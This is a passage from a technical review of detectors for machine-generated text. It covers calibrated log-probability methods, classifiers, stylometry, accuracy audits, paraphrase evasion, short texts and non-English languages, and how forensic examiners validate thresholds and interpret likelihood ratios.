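One explanation for the decline is that newer models write less predictably. Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Log-Likelihood, Simpson’s Paradox, and the Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, measured the decline with the *AUROC*, the probability that a detector scores a random generated text as more machine-like than a random human one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.96 on text from GPT-3.5 and 0.62 on text from GPT-5.4. They argue that the training that turns a language model into a chatbot made early chatbots put too much probability on the most likely words, and that developers have gradually reduced this problem.

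The same paper, from May 2026, shows that much of the remaining evidence disappears when a detector averages over tokens. In 4,000 texts, the average log-probability was only slightly higher for GPT-5.4 (−3.05) than for people (−3.22). When the researchers sorted the tokens into 50 groups by context, using the scorer's internal representation of the preceding words, the gap varied widely and reversed in some groups. A plain average mixes contexts where a probable word suggests a model with contexts where it suggests a person.

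To fix this, they calibrate each token's score before adding the scores up. A small neural network estimates how probable the score would be in that kind of context if a person had written the token, and how probable it would be if a model had. The ratio of these two probabilities is the token's likelihood ratio, and the detector sums the logarithms of these ratios. On GPT-5.4's text, this raised the AUROC of plain log-probability from 0.56 to 0.92 and that of a token-by-token version of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.63 to 0.85.

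An examiner might not get the same improvement, because the networks learned from other texts by the same generator in the same collection, and in a real case the generator may be unknown. The scorer also had only 125 million parameters, so the uncalibrated scores may look worse than they would with a better model. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark study, got an AUROC of about 0.91 from perplexity on its own texts. The diagnosis seems sound, and *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) reaches a similar one. It proposes a detector that examines the whole sequence of token probabilities, because a single score hides local anomalies.

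### Classifiers that learn from examples

A trained classifier doesn't start from a theory of how machine text differs. Its makers collect texts with known authorship and take a language model that already represents text well. They then adjust its parameters until its output separates the two groups. In a common design, the model turns the text into a list of numbers h, and a final layer converts these into a score between 0 and 1:

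score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training sets the weights w, the constant b, and some or all of the parameters that produce h. Pangram is a detector of this kind. According to Epoch AI, Pangram's makers say they reduce false alarms by hard-negative mining, finding human texts that the classifier gets wrong and training on them.

The method needs a large and varied collection of training texts, and it most often fails on material unlike that collection. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested an open classifier trained on GPT-2's output. At a threshold of 0.5, it labelled 95% of human passages as AI. In *Spotlights and Blindspots*, Stowe and Patil (2026) trained a classifier on RAID, a public benchmark of human and generated text. It labelled 96% of essays by pupils aged 11 to 17 as machine-generated. Its true positive rate on the main test sets was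 91%, but that is weak evidence of accuracy because the classifier labelled so little human writing as human.

### Stylometric features

Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, long predates language models. A stylometric detector counts features that a linguist could name and divides each count by the length of the text. Ochab, Matias and colleagues (2025), in *StylOch at PAN*, count dictionary forms of words, sequences of up to four parts of speech, pairs of grammatically linked words, and markers such as tense. Each kind can supply up to 1,500 features. The frequencies go into a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They trained the trees on more than 560,000 texts.

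Such a detector takes little computing power, and an examiner can see which features led to the result. At PAN 2025, it wrongly flagged 12% of human texts and missed 15% of generated ones. A simpler baseline that weighted short sequences of words wrongly flagged 11% and missed 9%.

Changes of genre between training and testing are a serious problem. On an earlier test, Ochab and colleagues' approach was trained on tweets, how-to articles and legal documents, then tested on reviews and news. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate) was 0.54, while the best entry reached 0.81. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a starker case, in which features tied to particular generators separated the training texts very well but never occurred in texts from another domain. The team kept measures of vocabulary and compressibility because these did carry over.

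### Rewriting

Mao and colleagues took a different route in 2024 with RAIDAR, which needs no token probabilities. *Counter Turing Test (CT^2)* (2024), a study of detection in Hindi, explains the principle: a language model asked to rewrite a text changes generated text less than human text. The examiner has a model rewrite the suspect text, counts the edits and calculates how much survived:

similarity = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer text

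The *edit distance* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. If a model rewrites "I really enjoyed your book." as "I enjoyed your book.", it has deleted seven characters, counting a space. The original is 27 characters long, so the similarity is 1 − 7 ÷ 27 = 0.74. A classifier then learns which similarities are typical of each kind of author, usually from several rewrites with different instructions.

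RAIDAR's score depends on the rewriting model and its instructions, so the examiner must keep both fixed. The method may also mistake carefully edited human prose for LLM text, because the model may change little of it. Researchers have applied RAIDAR to articles from the Russian operation Storm-1516, but neither Stowe and Patil nor the two audits of commercial detectors described next tested it. Its accuracy on current models is therefore much less certain than that of the leading classifiers.

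### How accurate detectors are now

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more generated text but also wrongly flags more human writing, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. In a 2025 audit, Jabarian and Imas matched 1,992 human passages of news, blogs, fiction, reviews and résumés with output from four then-current models. They capped the false positive rate and measured how much generated text each detector missed. At a cap of 0.01%, Pangram caught about 99% of the text from most of the models. GPTZero and Originality.ai did poorly at that cap and much better at 1%.

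The sample of 1,992 human passages is too small to test the strictest cap, 0.01%, precisely. The cap allows no false alarms in a sample that size, but a detector with a true false alarm rate of 0.15% would still have about a one in twenty chance of raising none. The human passages also came from public datasets, which a detector's makers could have used in training.

Epoch AI's test is more recent but smaller. It used detector versions from June 2026 and text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows its results alongside Jabarian and Imas's results at a fixed threshold of 0.5 and the error rates of two systems at PAN 2025. Ranges in the table cover the four generating models.

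| Test | Detector | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 0% | 97–99% |
| | GPTZero | 0.7% | 97–99.8% |
| | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 63–97% |
| Epoch AI, basic prompts | Pangram | 0% | 100% |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 99% |
| | Originality.ai | 4% | 99.7% |
| Epoch AI, style imitation | Pangram | 0% | 90% |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 89% |
| | Originality.ai | 4% | 82% |
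| Bevendorff and colleagues | Winning classifier | 0.6% | 98% |
| | Binoculars | 26% | 83% |

Originality.ai's 63% detection rate was for text by Claude Opus 4. When Jabarian and Imas tuned the threshold to each genre, it caught at least 95% of that model's text, with false positive rates of about 2% or less. Much of the apparent weakness therefore came from the threshold, which is a good reason to set thresholds using texts like those in the case. None of Epoch AI's 495 human passages set off Pangram or GPTZero, but a false positive rate as high as 0.6% could still produce that result. At that rate, an inbox with 9,800 human emails would have about 59 false alarms.

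PAN set a similar task in 2026. The organisers instructed models to mimic particular human authors and planned to include unfamiliar models in the test, as they had in 2025 (PAN, *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*, 2026). Thorat (2026), in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, reports second place with a mean score of 0.974 out of 1. That mean combines five measures, none of which is the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. A high mean does not guarantee few false alarms. PAN's own sample output has a slightly higher mean, 0.978, but wrongly flags 66 of 1,277 human texts, or 5%.

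The RAID leaderboard is well known but hard to use. GPTZero describes the benchmark as covering 11 domains, 12 models and 12 kinds of disguise, with true positive rates reported at false positive rates of 1% and 5%. Companies advertise their rankings. Trinka (2026) announced that it ranked first for academic text, and Grammarly says its detector ranked first on RAID's "quality benchmark", but ranking first in one category does not give the error rate on a phishing email. Among research detectors, Wizwand's *AI-generated text detection on RAID GPT-4 classic (test)*, a page that collects published results, ranks Kempton and colleagues' best calibrated detector first. It catches 31% of GPT-4's texts at an error rate of 0.1%. The same detector had an AUROC of 0.94 on text from GPT-5.4, so a high AUROC does not guarantee a useful result at a strict threshold.

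Free, open detectors remain well behind the best commercial ones. Stowe and Patil tested 15 versions on seven sets of texts, and each one performed close to chance on at least one set. They also compared accuracy on new human writing with the true positive rate on the original sets, and no detector exceeded 80% on both. Binoculars correctly classified 96% of the human texts but detected only half of the generated ones. In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li ran seven open detectors on unfamiliar models and domains and also found poor true positive rates at fixed false positive rates.

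### Paraphrase, editing and unfamiliar models

Most of these figures are for text that nobody had tried to disguise. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar et al., 2023) measured how automatic paraphrasing affected the detectors of the time. The AUROC of methods based on token probabilities fell from 0.965 to 0.252. A value below 0.5 means the detectors usually ranked the paraphrased text as more human than the human text. A trained classifier held up better, but its true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate dropped from 100% to 60%.

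Newer classifiers are better at detecting disguised text, but some still miss many of those texts. The winner at PAN 2025 missed 42% of paraphrased texts and was unaffected by every other disguise the organisers tried. Bevendorff and colleagues warn that the paraphrasing often damaged the text badly, so a fraudster might not be able to use it. Jabarian and Imas ran their generated passages through a commercial product that promises to make AI text look human. GPTZero then missed about half or more of them in most genres, and Originality.ai missed up to 21%. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages.

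In scientific writing, the three detectors in Epoch AI's test missed between 24% and 29% of the style imitations, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 that Gemini wrote. In fiction, Pangram missed one of 99. An overall miss rate of 10% therefore describes neither genre well. Doughman, Afzal and colleagues also found, in *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, that classifiers are highly sensitive to changes in style and text complexity.

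Editing creates mixed text, which PAN 2025 treated as a separate problem. Teams sorted documents into six categories, such as human text that a model had polished and model text that a person had edited. The best system reached an F1 of 0.65. Detectors can be very good at telling purely human text from purely machine text and still be unreliable at identifying what the person and the model each contributed to a mixed text.

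Detectors can sometimes recognise text from a model they weren't trained on. The PAN organisers kept all texts by OpenAI's o1 out of the training data because they had earlier found o1 much harder to detect for detectors trained only on other models. This time the detectors had no particular trouble with it, and the organisers are unsure why. A new model from a familiar family may resemble its predecessors enough for a classifier to recognise it. But an examiner can't assume that, and a detector's results on older models are weak evidence of how well it will detect text from a new one.

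Text length also affects error rates. On passages of fewer than 50 words, GPTZero's false positive rate reached 3.3% in one genre and Pangram's reached 2.5%. Originality.ai refused to score some of these passages, which is arguably the right way to handle a one-line message.

### Readers with practice

The studies in which people did no better than chance used untrained readers or academics without particular experience of chatbots. People who use chatbots a lot are much better at recognizing generated text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired annotators to judge whether 300 English nonfiction articles were written by people or by models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about one article and beat most of the detectors in the study, even on paraphrased text. These users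 had received no special training or feedback.

The readers also explained their decisions, which relied on particular words and on larger features that detectors have trouble measuring. An examiner can check such an explanation against the text, which is impossible with a score alone. But the result comes from a panel of five reading whole articles from models that are now old, so one analyst reading a two-line message should not claim the same accuracy.

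### A limit on any detector

The limit that Sadasivan and colleagues proved for even the best detector depends on the *total variation distance*, or TV, between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. For every possible detector,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

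The total variation distance (TV) between human and generated text is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of texts. The texts a detector flags form one such set, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Averaging this limit, capped at 1, over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives a maximum AUROC of 0.5 + TV − TV²/2. If TV is 0.2, the maximum is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector could then catch at most 21% of generated texts, so a flag would have a likelihood ratio of at most 21.

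The bound is a theorem, so the argument is over how small TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues offered some evidence that it shrinks as models improve, but recent audits suggest that it is still large for ordinary chatbot prose. On Epoch AI's basic prompts, Pangram caught every generated passage and flagged no human one, which would hardly be possible unless TV were close to 1 for those passages. The bound matters more when an adversary trains a model to imitate a particular group of people, a case that Sadasivan and colleagues raise.

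Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound for a single text but point out that an investigator often has many, such as the posts from one Twitter account. If the posts are independent samples from one source, the TV between collections of human and machine posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows. The number needed for a given accuracy rises roughly with 1 ÷ TV², where TV is the value for a single post, so halving that value means collecting about four times as many posts.

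Suppose that a weak detector flags 60% of a model's posts and 40% of a person's. It is nearly useless on one post, but over 100 independent posts, a model's account would average 60 flags and a person's 40. An investigator who treats any account with more than 50 flags as a model's would wrongly accuse about 2% of human accounts and miss about 3% of machine ones. A campaign is therefore easier to detect than a single message. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that longer texts help in a similar way. A single short phishing email is harder to detect because it provides neither many messages nor a long text.

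The weak point of this reply is its assumption that the samples are independent. Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a version for dependent samples, but no formula removes an error that repeats across samples. If the detector tends to flag a non-native speaker's formal English, it may flag 60% of that person's posts, and testing more of them will only increase confidence in a false accusation. Copies of one template also add hardly any new evidence.

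Generated text can also contain stretches that look entirely human. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) extends the mathematics to this case and finds that detection gets harder as these stretches make up more of the text. The same problem arises on a larger scale when a person and a model share an account. If a person wrote half of the 100 posts, the account would average 50 flags, which is exactly the investigator's threshold.

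## Testing a detector on material like the case

A detector's error rate is measured on particular texts, and the text in a case may be quite different from them. In *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* (2022), Grant argues that forensic linguists should validate their protocol for answering the question in a case instead of validating general systems. For a detector, this means running it on texts of known authorship that resemble the disputed one and counting its mistakes.

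The examiner preserves the original, records every conversion, gathers human and generated comparison texts, measures the detector's errors on them, and then sets a threshold. The examiner should score the suspect text only after setting the threshold, because anyone who has seen the score can find reasons to set the threshold just below it.

Grant presents his first big case as a warning. In August 2004, London's Metropolitan Police phoned him about an anonymous document of about thirty pages. The caller said the police had arrested a high-value terrorist and would have to release him in forty hours unless they could prove he wrote it. So Grant knew which answer the police wanted before he saw the document, and he now thinks he had compromised the analysis from the start.

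### Preserving the original

Suppose a firm receives an email in English, apparently from a Polish supplier, asking it to send future payments to a new account. The clerk who notices it will probably forward it or paste it into a chat, and either can change the spacing, punctuation and formatting. The examiner should therefore obtain the original file from the mail server, including its headers, and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file. The examiner should then work only on a copy and log each program used to convert it, along with the program's version, settings and output.

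A detector can react to things that a reader cannot see. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, studied this in 1,882 Russian documents. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, generated 1,079 of them from 45 writing tasks. Each task came as a neutral brief, a strict editorial brief, and a brief telling the model to avoid typical features of machine text. The other 803 documents were human texts published before 2022, including news, scientific papers, translations and SEO copy, which websites publish to rank higher in search results. Kirichenko scored the documents with a style index, a trained classifier, the average log-probability under an open model, and a language model acting as a judge.

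Removing the markers for bold type from one generated document reversed the classifier's verdict, though the text's 14,485 characters stayed the same. Six versions of the classifier had estimated the probability of machine authorship at 97% or more, and their estimates fell to between 3% and 23%. Kirichenko's software strips these markers before scoring, but first it uses them to tell headings from prose. Without them, it treated some headings as prose, and its count of bold fragments fell from 76 to zero.

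That was an extreme case. Across a panel of 60 documents, changing the markup reversed an average of 2.3% of the classifier's decisions. Kirichenko also built the classifier to count formatting features, so a commercial detector may be less sensitive. But an examiner usually doesn't know how a commercial detector handles formatting, and testing it on reformatted copies of the comparison texts takes little effort.

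Faulty conversion can do more damage. At an early stage, 97 of Kirichenko's human documents contained repeated sentences, mostly because of errors in extracting text from web pages, and none of the generated ones did. The classifier flagged all 28 articles from the news site Lenta that had heavy repetition and none of the site's 32 others. Kirichenko repaired most of the faults before the final analysis.

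In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) found a similar weakness in a detector they had trained on Czech. It correctly classified 71.6% of essays by native-speaking schoolchildren as human-written. Some of the essays contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces. When they replaced these with ordinary spaces, the detector classified only 42.4% correctly.

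The suspect text and both sets of comparison texts should therefore go through the same clean-up. Ozaman (2026) gives a good model in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, a test of detectors on Kazakh. Ozaman removed formatting codes and invisible characters from both human and generated passages, and standardized quotation marks, dashes and spaces. The uncleaned original still matters because odd characters may be evidence of copying or disguise, though they may also have an innocent cause. About 5% of Ozaman's human passages contained Latin letters that look like Cyrillic ones.

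### Building the comparison sets

For the supplier's email, the human set should be emails written in English by Polish suppliers, similar in length and preferably about payments. The firm's archive may hold hundreds. The safest are those written before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Ozaman used this rule to collect 3,811 human passages from a May 2022 copy of Wikipedia and from web pages captured before the release.

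An early date doesn't make a text suitable. When Ozaman, a native speaker, read a random sample of 52 human passages from the finished collection, only 33 were sound. Others broke off, were partly in Russian or read like machine translation. An examiner should read at least a sample of the comparison texts.

Old texts may also differ from what people write now. Kirichenko cites research in which words listed as typical of chatbots became rarer in scientific abstracts soon after the lists appeared. If the difference matters, the examiner can ask people to write new texts under supervision. Adding recent emails of unknown origin is a worse solution because models may have written some of them. If models wrote 2% of a supposedly human set, those texts could take up the whole top 1% of scores, and a threshold set to flag only that 1% would miss most generated text.

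For the generated set, the examiner should use several current models and the kinds of prompt that a fraudster might use, including requests to imitate a style or polish a draft. The examiner should not rely on one prompt, because a prompt can affect different detectors in opposite ways. Asking models to avoid typical machine features made their texts score as slightly less machine-like on three of Kirichenko's measures, but slightly more machine-like according to the judge. The style index changed by about −1.8 points and the judge's score by about +0.5, both on scales of 100.

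The human and generated texts should differ only in authorship, because a detector can exploit any other difference. In Kirichenko's collection, no website or model supplied both kinds of text. A baseline given only each document's source had a median AUROC of 1.000, and a classifier using 22 features of style had 0.997. The style features may well be useful, but we can't tell from this collection how much of the 0.997 comes from authorship. The baseline was also useless as a detector, because at the usual threshold of 0.5 it typically flagged every human text from a website that was not in its training data.

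Careful matching reduces this problem but does not remove it. In Ozaman's test material, 86% of human passages contained a digit, compared with 28% of generated ones. A simple classifier using 23 surface statistics, such as punctuation rates and variation in sentence length, separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.979. Ozaman points out that the human passages were extracts from longer pages while the generated ones were complete compositions, so some of the classifier's success comes from that difference. An examiner can run the same sort of check, and if length, digits and punctuation almost separate the two sets, the sets need better matching before anyone tests the detector.

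Genre needs particular attention because a detector's false positive rate can rise sharply when a genre is missing from its training texts. Kirichenko trained and tested the classifier on eighteen different splits of the collection, and its median false positive rate was 3.8%. When the training texts contained no SEO copy, the rate was 31%, and the classifier wrongly flagged 38% of the human SEO copy and 52% of the scientific papers.

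### Fixing the threshold

An examiner can set a threshold by ranking the suspect text's score among those of the human comparison texts. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, do this with a method called conformal calibration. If there are m human texts and k of them score at least as high as the suspect text, then

p = (1 + k) ÷ (m + 1)

The examiner flags the text if p is no higher than the chosen false positive rate. If the supplier's email outscores all but one of 199 human emails, p = 2 ÷ 200, or 1%. With only 98 human emails, even a score above all of them gives p = 1 ÷ 99, just over 1%. The examiner therefore needs at least 99 human texts to use a 1% false positive rate.

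That minimum still leaves the threshold very uncertain. In Janga and Zhan's simulations with 100 human texts, a threshold meant to give a 1% false positive rate actually gave anywhere from 0.02% to 3.7%. With 1,000 texts, the range was 0.5% to 1.8%. In an inbox with 9,800 human emails, a 3.7% rate would mean about 360 false alarms instead of 98.

The method's guarantee applies to the mix of comparison texts as a whole, but it can fail for one kind of text in the mix. Janga and Zhan set a 5% threshold for average log-probability on a mix of encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, all cut to 50 tokens. That threshold flagged 13.2% of the human-written encyclopedia passages and 0.8% of the news.

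The examiner should use some comparison texts to choose the threshold and others to check it. Ozaman set thresholds on 391 human passages and tested them on 1,530 others. One classifier wrongly flagged 76 human passages per 1,000 at its default threshold and 8 per 1,000 after the adjustment. The 95% interval for the second figure was wide, from 1 to 37, because it included the uncertainty in the threshold. Ozaman also acknowledges choosing the final detector after seeing test results. That detector's false positive rate was 0.9% on the test passages and 1.5% on the 391 passages used to set thresholds, and Ozaman considers the 1.5% figure less biased.

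### When no comparison set can be built

Sometimes nobody can assemble suitable test texts, for example because the suspect message is a single line or is in a language or genre with almost no datable human examples. The examiner should then report that the question cannot be answered with the detector. Citing the vendor's error rate instead would hide the lack of a suitable test.

A detector may still help an examiner decide what to investigate next. The examiner can run it on the available collections most similar to the case material and report both the highest and lowest error rates. If the result changes from one collection to another, it is too unstable to use as evidence. Account records, payment details and drafts may show whether an LLM wrote the text without the need for a detector.

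Janga and Zhan propose a formal rule for abstaining when comparison texts are available but the detector is too weak. Before scoring the suspect text, the examiner chooses a minimum true positive rate. If the detector's rate for texts of that length is clearly below the minimum, the result is "insufficient evidence at this length". The suspect text's score doesn't affect this decision, so the examiner can't use the rule to avoid an unwelcome result. With a minimum of 80%, the rule rejected all three detectors they tested at every length up to 200 tokens.

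An abstention is not evidence that a person wrote the text.

### Short texts

A detector that averages its evidence over tokens gives more variable scores to short texts, just as the average of ten dice rolls varies more than the average of 200. Janga and Zhan work out what this does to a fixed threshold. Suppose that human texts have the same average score at every length and that the threshold has a chosen false positive rate at n₀ tokens. At n tokens,

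false positive rate = 1 − Φ(z × √(n ÷ n₀))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability equal to the chosen rate (2.33 for 1%). A threshold with a 1% false positive rate at 200 tokens gives 5% at 100 tokens, 12% at 50 and 30% at 10.

Binoculars behaved much as the formula predicts. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens, it flagged 29% of them at 10 tokens. With average log-probability, the share flagged instead fell to 1%. The scorer has little context at the start of a text, so it assigns lower probabilities to the tokens in any short text, which moved human texts further below the threshold. Since shorter texts don't always produce more false alarms, an examiner has to measure the effect of length on the detector in question.

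Setting a separate threshold for each text length controls the false positive rate, but short texts still contain less evidence. At a false positive rate of about 5%, Binoculars detected 59% of generated texts at 200 tokens, 22% at 50 and 11% at 10. A flag on a 10-token message therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 2. Janga and Zhan estimate that a detector using average log-probability would need about 1,100 tokens to detect 80% of the generated texts.

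These older methods did not learn from examples. Trained classifiers can do much better on short texts if they are trained on texts like those they are tested on. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on 125-character samples of scientific writing, or roughly twenty words, for three detectors trained on texts of the same length from the same collection. This is encouraging for an examiner who has plenty of similar material to train on. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, the best classifier's AUROC rose by about 7.5% as post length increased from 50 characters to more than 150.

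A detector trained on generated texts that are shorter than the human ones can flag human writing because it is short. Ozaman's training material had this imbalance. At its default threshold, one classifier flagged 7.6% of full human passages but 24.4% of human excerpts cut to 50 words. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with wrongly flagged human texts averaging 221 words and correctly cleared ones averaging 421.

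### Languages other than English

Ozaman tested five popular free detectors on Kazakh text, though all five had been trained on English. At their default settings, their false positive rates ranged from 0% to 81.4%, and the detector with no false positives also caught no generated text. When Ozaman reset the thresholds to flag about 1% of human passages, none caught more than 1.3% of generated ones. If models had written 5% of the texts submitted to the detector Fakespot, 93% of its flags at the default setting would have been on human-written texts.

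Training a detector on local material can improve results. Ozaman combined a classifier trained on Kazakh with Binoculars, which together caught 85% of test passages from the models used in training and 61% of passages from two models built for Kazakh. A fraudster who used a local model would therefore have been harder to catch than one who used a global model.

The alphabet can matter as much as the language. Kazakhstan is moving from Cyrillic to a Latin-based alphabet. One classifier detected 98.8% of generated passages in Cyrillic but none after software transliterated them. Converting the text back before scoring restored the rate to 99%. An examiner who unknowingly works from a transliterated copy could lose all the evidence the classifier would have provided.

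Al Ali and colleagues tested a commercial detector, Plagramme, on Czech texts, using up to 100 documents from each of several collections. It wrongly flagged 6% of human news articles and 4% or less of most other human texts, and it missed 35% of articles by a Llama model. The researchers' own simpler classifier was nearly perfect on the kind of text it had trained on but flagged 80% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT was released.

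### Writers using a second language

The concern about bias goes back to *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), the test of seven detectors that Mikros describes. It used 91 English essays by Chinese students and 88 by American eighth-graders. Al Ali and colleagues report that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same fifth of the Chinese students' essays. Asking ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the Chinese students' essays greatly reduced the false alarms, and simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays increased them. This suggests that the detectors of the time treated a limited vocabulary as a sign of machine authorship.

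When Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme on the same essays, it flagged 23.1% of the Chinese students' and none of the Americans'. That is a clear improvement, but the gap remains large. In Czech, they found no consistent bias in any of three kinds of detector. Essays by learners of Czech were less predictable to a language model than those by native-speaking pupils. The researchers think that, in a language with so many word endings, grammatical errors make a text less predictable and outweigh the effect of a small vocabulary.

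A much larger test in English also gave mixed results. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American school pupils, including 10,664 by pupils still learning English. Most detectors were more likely to flag the learners, but the effect was statistically clear and substantial for only four. Desklib, the most accurate detector, gave the two groups almost the same average score. That seems to support the argument in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) that a carefully developed detector need not be biased against non-native writers. But a Desklib detector also flagged 79.6% of human essays in Ozaman's Kazakh test, so its good result in American schools is a poor guide to how it will perform elsewhere.

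Professional editing can also change a detector's error rate. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, each paired with a version corrected by a professional editor. The manuscripts came from Wordvice, the editing company where Jeong works. On those from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate from 25% to 32% but lowered MAGE's from 17% to 8%. The study had no comparison group of native speakers, so it can't measure bias against non-native ones. It does show that an error rate measured on unedited manuscripts would be wrong for a paper that an editor had polished.

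Text length may explain part of the gap between native and non-native writers. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported a significant difference between the two groups only for texts under 300 words, its recommended minimum. The same paper notes anecdotal evidence that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI. That is a reason to test for the problem, but it does not establish how large the problem is.

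In the supplier case, the relevant false positive rate is the one for Polish clerks writing in English.

### What a rise in flagged posts can show

Base rates create another difficulty when investigators apply a tested detector to a large collection. In *Beyond Speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) looked for generated text in MultiClaim, a collection of social media posts that professionals had fact-checked. They trained two versions of Google's open model Gemma 2 as detectors, and flagged a post if one version was completely confident that a machine wrote it and the other did not completely disagree. The share of flagged posts rose from 0.93% in 2021 to 1.85% in 2023, with around 25,000 posts in each year.

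These figures include false alarms and omit the generated posts that the detectors missed. If the true positive and false positive rates are known, an investigator can correct for both:

prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

On a separate benchmark of social media posts, Macko and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 1.08% and a true positive rate of 49.9%. For 2023, the formula gives (1.85 − 1.08) ÷ (49.9 − 1.08), or about 1.6%. Out of 100,000 posts, the expected numbers are:

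| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model wrote it | 787 | 791 | 1,578 |
| A person wrote it | 1,063 | 97,359 | 98,422 |

Only 787 of the 1,850 flagged posts, about 43%, would be generated. Macko and colleagues instead assume a precision of at least 93%, the lowest they found on their benchmarks. But models had written at least half of the texts in every benchmark and perhaps only 1–2% of the MultiClaim posts, and precision measured at one base rate doesn't apply at such a different one. Their estimate that models generated or modified at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts is still close to the corrected figure, because the generated posts the detector missed happen to offset most of its false alarms.

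The corrected figure depends heavily on the false positive rate. On another benchmark, made up of student essays and news, the rate was 5.8%. Using it gives a prevalence of about −4%, which is impossible, so that rate can't be right for these posts. Even the 1.08% rate gives a slightly negative result for 2021. If every flag in 2021 was a false alarm, the false positive rate was 0.93%. With that rate, the estimated prevalence for 2023 is 1.9% and the precision is about 51%, so an investigator who accused the author of a flagged post would be wrong about half the time.

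The rise between the two years is more reliable than either year's figure. If the false positive rate stayed the same, false positives added about equally to both figures and cannot explain why one is twice the other. Using the social media error rates, the increase of 0.92 percentage points in flagged posts corresponds to about 1.9 points in prevalence. Chance is also unlikely to explain the rise, since the detectors flagged roughly 230 posts in 2021 and 460 in 2023.

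A change in the kinds of posts collected could still produce a false trend. The detectors flagged 4.7% of Polish posts but only 0.64% of posts on Twitter, so a collection that shifted toward Polish posts and away from Twitter would show a rise even if nobody had used a model. Macko and colleagues also found an increase within one platform, X, where the flagged share of posts about the 2024 US election went from 0.44% in January to 2.39% in November. Comparing posts of similar length in the same language and on the same platform would make such a trend more convincing.

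### From a score to a likelihood ratio

A threshold discards information by treating a score just above it in the same way as a much higher one. To keep that information, an examiner can compare how often generated texts and human texts receive a particular score:

likelihood ratio = density of the score among generated texts ÷ density of the score among human texts

The density is the height of a smooth curve fitted to each set's scores. A score's weight as evidence depends on the kind of text being tested. For average log-probability on 200-token texts, Janga and Zhan fitted normal curves with a mean of −3.00 and a standard deviation of 0.46 for generated texts, and −3.46 and 0.42 for human ones. A text scoring −2.6 then has a likelihood ratio of about 5. On their 10-token texts, where the curves are much wider and closer together, the same score gives a ratio of about 0.6, which slightly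 favours a human author.

A 200-token text scoring −2.0 would have a ratio of about 36, but an examiner should be wary of this figure. According to the fitted curve, only about one human text in 4,000 scores that high, so a comparison set of a thousand texts may include none. The ratio would then depend more on the shape of the curve than on the data. Janga and Zhan found that normal curves fit average log-probability fairly well but describe the extremes of Binoculars scores poorly.

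Logistic regression is a common alternative to fitting two curves. It uses a + b × score to estimate the logarithm of the odds that a text is generated, with a and b chosen to fit the comparison texts. These odds depend partly on how many texts of each kind the examiner collected. If there were three generated texts for every human one, the examiner divides the odds by 3 to get the likelihood ratio. Similarly, even if a commercial detector's "98% AI" is accurate for the vendor's own mix of texts, it includes a base rate that may be wrong for the case.

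The ratios also need checking on texts that had no part in fitting them. When a method is well calibrated, a ratio of 10 turns up ten times as often among generated texts as among human ones. Forensic scientists summarise performance with the *log-likelihood-ratio cost*, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1 ÷ LR) over generated texts + average of log₂(1 + LR) over human texts]

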